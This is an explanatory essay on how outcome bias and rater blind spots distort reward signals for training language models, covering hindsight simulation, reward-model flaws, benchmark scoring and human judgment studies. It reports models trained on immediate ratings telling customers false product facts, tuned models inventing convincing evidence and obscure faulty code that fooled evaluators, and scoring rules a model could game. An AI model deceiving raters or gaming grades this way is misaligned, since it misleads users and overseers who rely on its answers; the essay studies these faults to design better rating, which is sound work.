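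Developers can test a rubric for these faults before training on it by adding a stock caveat or some padding to old forecasts and seeing whether the scores rise. They can also weight the criteria by how well each predicted accuracy over thousands of past forecasts, as Karvetski and colleagues did with their markers. The weights would then depend on past results, but the outcome of a new forecast wouldn't affect its grade.

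Such weights may stop working once a model trains on them, because a feature that good forecasters share may not be what makes them good. The tournament's organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 who took the course wrote longer explanations than the 199 who received no training, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. Their explanations also contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, even after adjusting for length. Yet over the three seasons combined, their forecasts were no more accurate.

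## Whether raters should see the outcome

A rater who doesn't know the outcome can't mark a forecast down for bad luck, but can still be misled. Suppose the customs model finds that a required form is missing from the importer's file but tells the importer that the papers are in order. Unless the rater checks the file too, the answer will probably get a good grade. Customs then rejects the shipment and names the missing form. A rater who sees the rejection notice learns that the answer was false, which nobody could have learned from its text.

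### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should see the outcome of advice before they judge it. A rater who judges immediately has to predict how the advice will work out, and the advice influences that prediction. A model can therefore earn a higher rating by making raters too optimistic.

In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a customer questions a chatbot about three products, then picks one or none. A language model, called the "world model", then simulates whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot can't influence the simulated consequence. The rater compares two episodes, including their simulated consequences, and developers use the rater's labels to train the chatbot with PPO or DPO as usual.

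Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Each option had a price and eight features, visible to the chatbot but not the customer. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the world model and the rater, and produced 10,000 training comparisons per task. The customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable option was available for $1,200 scored 0.8. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B.

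| Training | Average rating, −1 to 1 | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated at once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated after a simulated consequence | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, rated at once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after a simulated consequence | 0.35 | 0.18 |

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with RLHS said that none had it. Even a crude simulation of the consequences, run by the small chatbot's own model, gave an average benefit of 0.12 under PPO.

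Two hundred people then tried two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
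| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. But the participants were testing finished chatbots, and a language model had produced all the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well human labellers would use simulated consequences.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

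Raters can also miss errors in material in front of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference tuning makes this worse. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

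| Task and training reward | Change in approval after tuning | Wrong answers accepted, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

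The models' accuracy barely improved after tuning, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the cause. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and that the reward models never received the stories. The model being trained couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so persuasiveness was the main thing left to reward.

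According to their write-up on ICLR Blogposts, they first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. With the new model but the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, so the acceptance rates in the table still describe the original models. It is now doubtful that ordinary preference tuning would produce such models.

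The repair also bears on whether raters need to see outcomes. The repaired reward model had the story, which was the evidence missing from the earlier version, but no answer key. Tuning a model against it still taught that model to answer correctly.

### Hidden facts and bad luck

Showing a rater a single result, real or simulated, brings back outcome bias. Even if a world model correctly gives the shipment a 70% chance of clearing, a single draw makes "certainly" look like the better answer whenever the simulated shipment clears. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt stops the chatbot from manipulating the draw, but it doesn't stop the rater from rewarding luck.

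Liang and colleagues' shopping task avoids this problem because whether a television has 8K resolution was settled before the conversation began. Their results therefore support showing raters hidden facts, but don't establish what happens when the consequence depends on chance.

Their mathematical argument leaves this open too. It assumes a rater whose choices depend on the total reward in each episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the rater sees N further steps, the error in the difference between two episodes' totals is at most

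γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at one step. With γ at 0.5 and rewards between −1 and 1, five steps leave an error of at most 0.06. The theorem shows that looking further ahead helps, but following one shipment for longer still shows the rater only one shipment.

As Baron and Hershey accept, a result is fair evidence about a decision when it reveals something the decision maker knew. In the customs example, the result revealed that a form was missing. The model had this information, but its answer stated that the papers were in order, so the rater should mark the answer down heavily. The same mark would be fair if customs had overlooked the omission and cleared the shipment.

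Now suppose the papers are complete, the model reports the backlog and gives a 70% chance, and customs happens to pick the container for inspection. The model could not have predicted which container customs would pick, and its estimate already allowed for an inspection, so the rater learns nothing new about the answer from the delay.

The bare fact that customs held the shipment doesn't separate these cases well. Suppose one answer in ten conceals a missing form, and customs holds 95% of those shipments and 30% of the others. A hold then raises the chance of concealment from 10% to only

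0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 26%

so about three quarters of held shipments would come with honest answers. The reason for the hold is much more informative than the hold itself. Better still, raters could see the file as it stood on Monday for every shipment, including those that cleared. They would then catch the missing form without learning the result.

### Showing several simulated results

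Some consequences are hard to capture in a file. An importer's losses from a delay may depend on warehouse fees, customers and what the importer did after reading the advice. One possible compromise is to show the rater several simulated results in proportion to their probability. For the honest forecast, the rater would see ten versions of the week, with the shipment clearing in seven and customs holding it in three. No published test of this proposal has turned up.

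In principle it would keep the benefit of RLHS. If the form were missing and the simulator had the file, nearly all ten versions would end with a notice naming the form. For the honest forecast, three holds in ten would match the 30% risk the answer stated.

Suppose raters see simulated shipments and choose whichever forecast is closer to the share that clear. If they saw exactly seven clearances in ten, the honest 70% forecast would beat a 95% forecast every time. Drawing the results at random would work less well, but even a few draws would help. The 95% forecast would win 70% of comparisons with one draw, 34% with three and 15% with ten.

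The weak point is the simulator. If it wrongly gives the shipment a 90% chance, the rater sees nine clearances and the 95% forecast wins. Training would then pass on the simulator's overconfidence. Current models are often overconfident in this way. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,553 forecasts about a simulated food-delivery company from 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it 44.8% of the time.

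A developer who has a reliable probability can use a Brier score to grade the forecast without raters. Showing raters several results would be more useful for advice, where people have to weigh a likely small saving against an unlikely large loss. Raters might still focus on the single worst result, and only an experiment could settle whether they do.

### Reducing outcome bias in human raters

Withholding the result from raters is the only way to rule out outcome bias completely, and professional expertise is no substitute. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Changing only the harm, from temporary to permanent, lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points. Judges and lawyers also assessed a company director's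 conduct more harshly when they knew the company had gone bankrupt.

When raters have to know the result, instructions to ignore it are a weak safeguard. Aiyer and colleagues found the bias even among people who said results shouldn't count. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested stronger measures in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer spends money on the fruit pickers' kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills three people. Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely all along and blamed the farmer more.

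Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result reduced the bias somewhat, as did having them consider other ways the story could have ended, but neither removed it. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best. The effect of the outcome also depended on what people were asked. In the first experiment, the farmer's apparent negligence and the apparent risk explained most of the flood's effect on blame, but only about a third of its effect on the punishment people thought the farmer deserved. Labellers may therefore do better if the form asks whether Monday's evidence supported the answer rather than which answer deserves a reward.

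Studies disagree about whether judging cases side by side reduces the influence of outcomes. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, showed people a lucky and an unlucky person who had behaved in the same way, and the vast majority blamed them equally. But Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, compared someone with fair intentions and a bad result with someone who had selfish intentions and a good result. Participants gave more weight to the results when they judged the two people together than separately, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped people who judged the pair together.

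Journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author of Sezer and colleagues' paper, over concerns about the data. The paper's other three authors say on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in Gino's papers, that she wasn't involved in collecting the data for any of these five experiments.

The two findings are compatible. A side-by-side comparison makes it obvious that only luck differs when two people behave identically, but if their behaviour differs too, the result is an easy way to choose between them. Pairwise labelling is closer to the second case, because answers A and B differ in their reasoning and the result makes one of them look better.

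For pairwise labels, the simplest arrangement is to show raters both answers and Monday's file but hide the result. If a developer also wants to learn from Friday's result, raters could choose first and then see it. They could then change their choice only by naming a fact that was already true on Monday and that an answer misstated or left out. Alternatively, different raters could each score one answer, and the developer could derive the preference from the scores. Where an expert's probability exists, raters can compare the forecasts with it directly.

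A developer could measure a labelling team's bias by showing half the team answer A with a cleared shipment and the other half the same answer with a held shipment, then comparing the scores. This test can't produce a preference between A and B because it uses only one answer.

### When the result shapes the yardstick

Hiding the result from raters isn't enough if the people who prepare their materials know it. Argo-Bench includes 72 forecasting tasks, and its grading program measures each error on a scale centred on a reference forecast. Most of the reference forecasts repeat the latest figure. The developers fixed 22 others in advance, and Tomitsuka and colleagues disclose that they could see the true value when they set seven of those. Five of the seven were between 2.4% and 3% above the true value.

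The tasks also gave the models these numbers as company estimates to check. A model that copied the estimate would have scored about 30 out of 100 on four of the forecasts and 60 on another, although a forecast as inaccurate as the typical reference is meant to score zero. Leaving out the six affected tasks changed no overall score by more than 3.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first.

The outcome can also distort the scale used to score a forecast. A common scoring method divides a forecast's error by the reference's error on the same outcome, and counts any score below zero as zero. Tomitsuka and colleagues calculated that under this rule, models could have raised their expected scores, based on their own beliefs, by narrowing their ranges in 71.9% of cases. They used a fixed scale instead, which made the honest range the best choice in 96.7% of cases.

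The same care applies to whoever assembles Monday's file for the customs labels. Someone who knows that customs held the shipment may include the notice about the backlog and leave out the importer's good record. Developers could prevent this by saving the file on Monday, before anyone knows the result.
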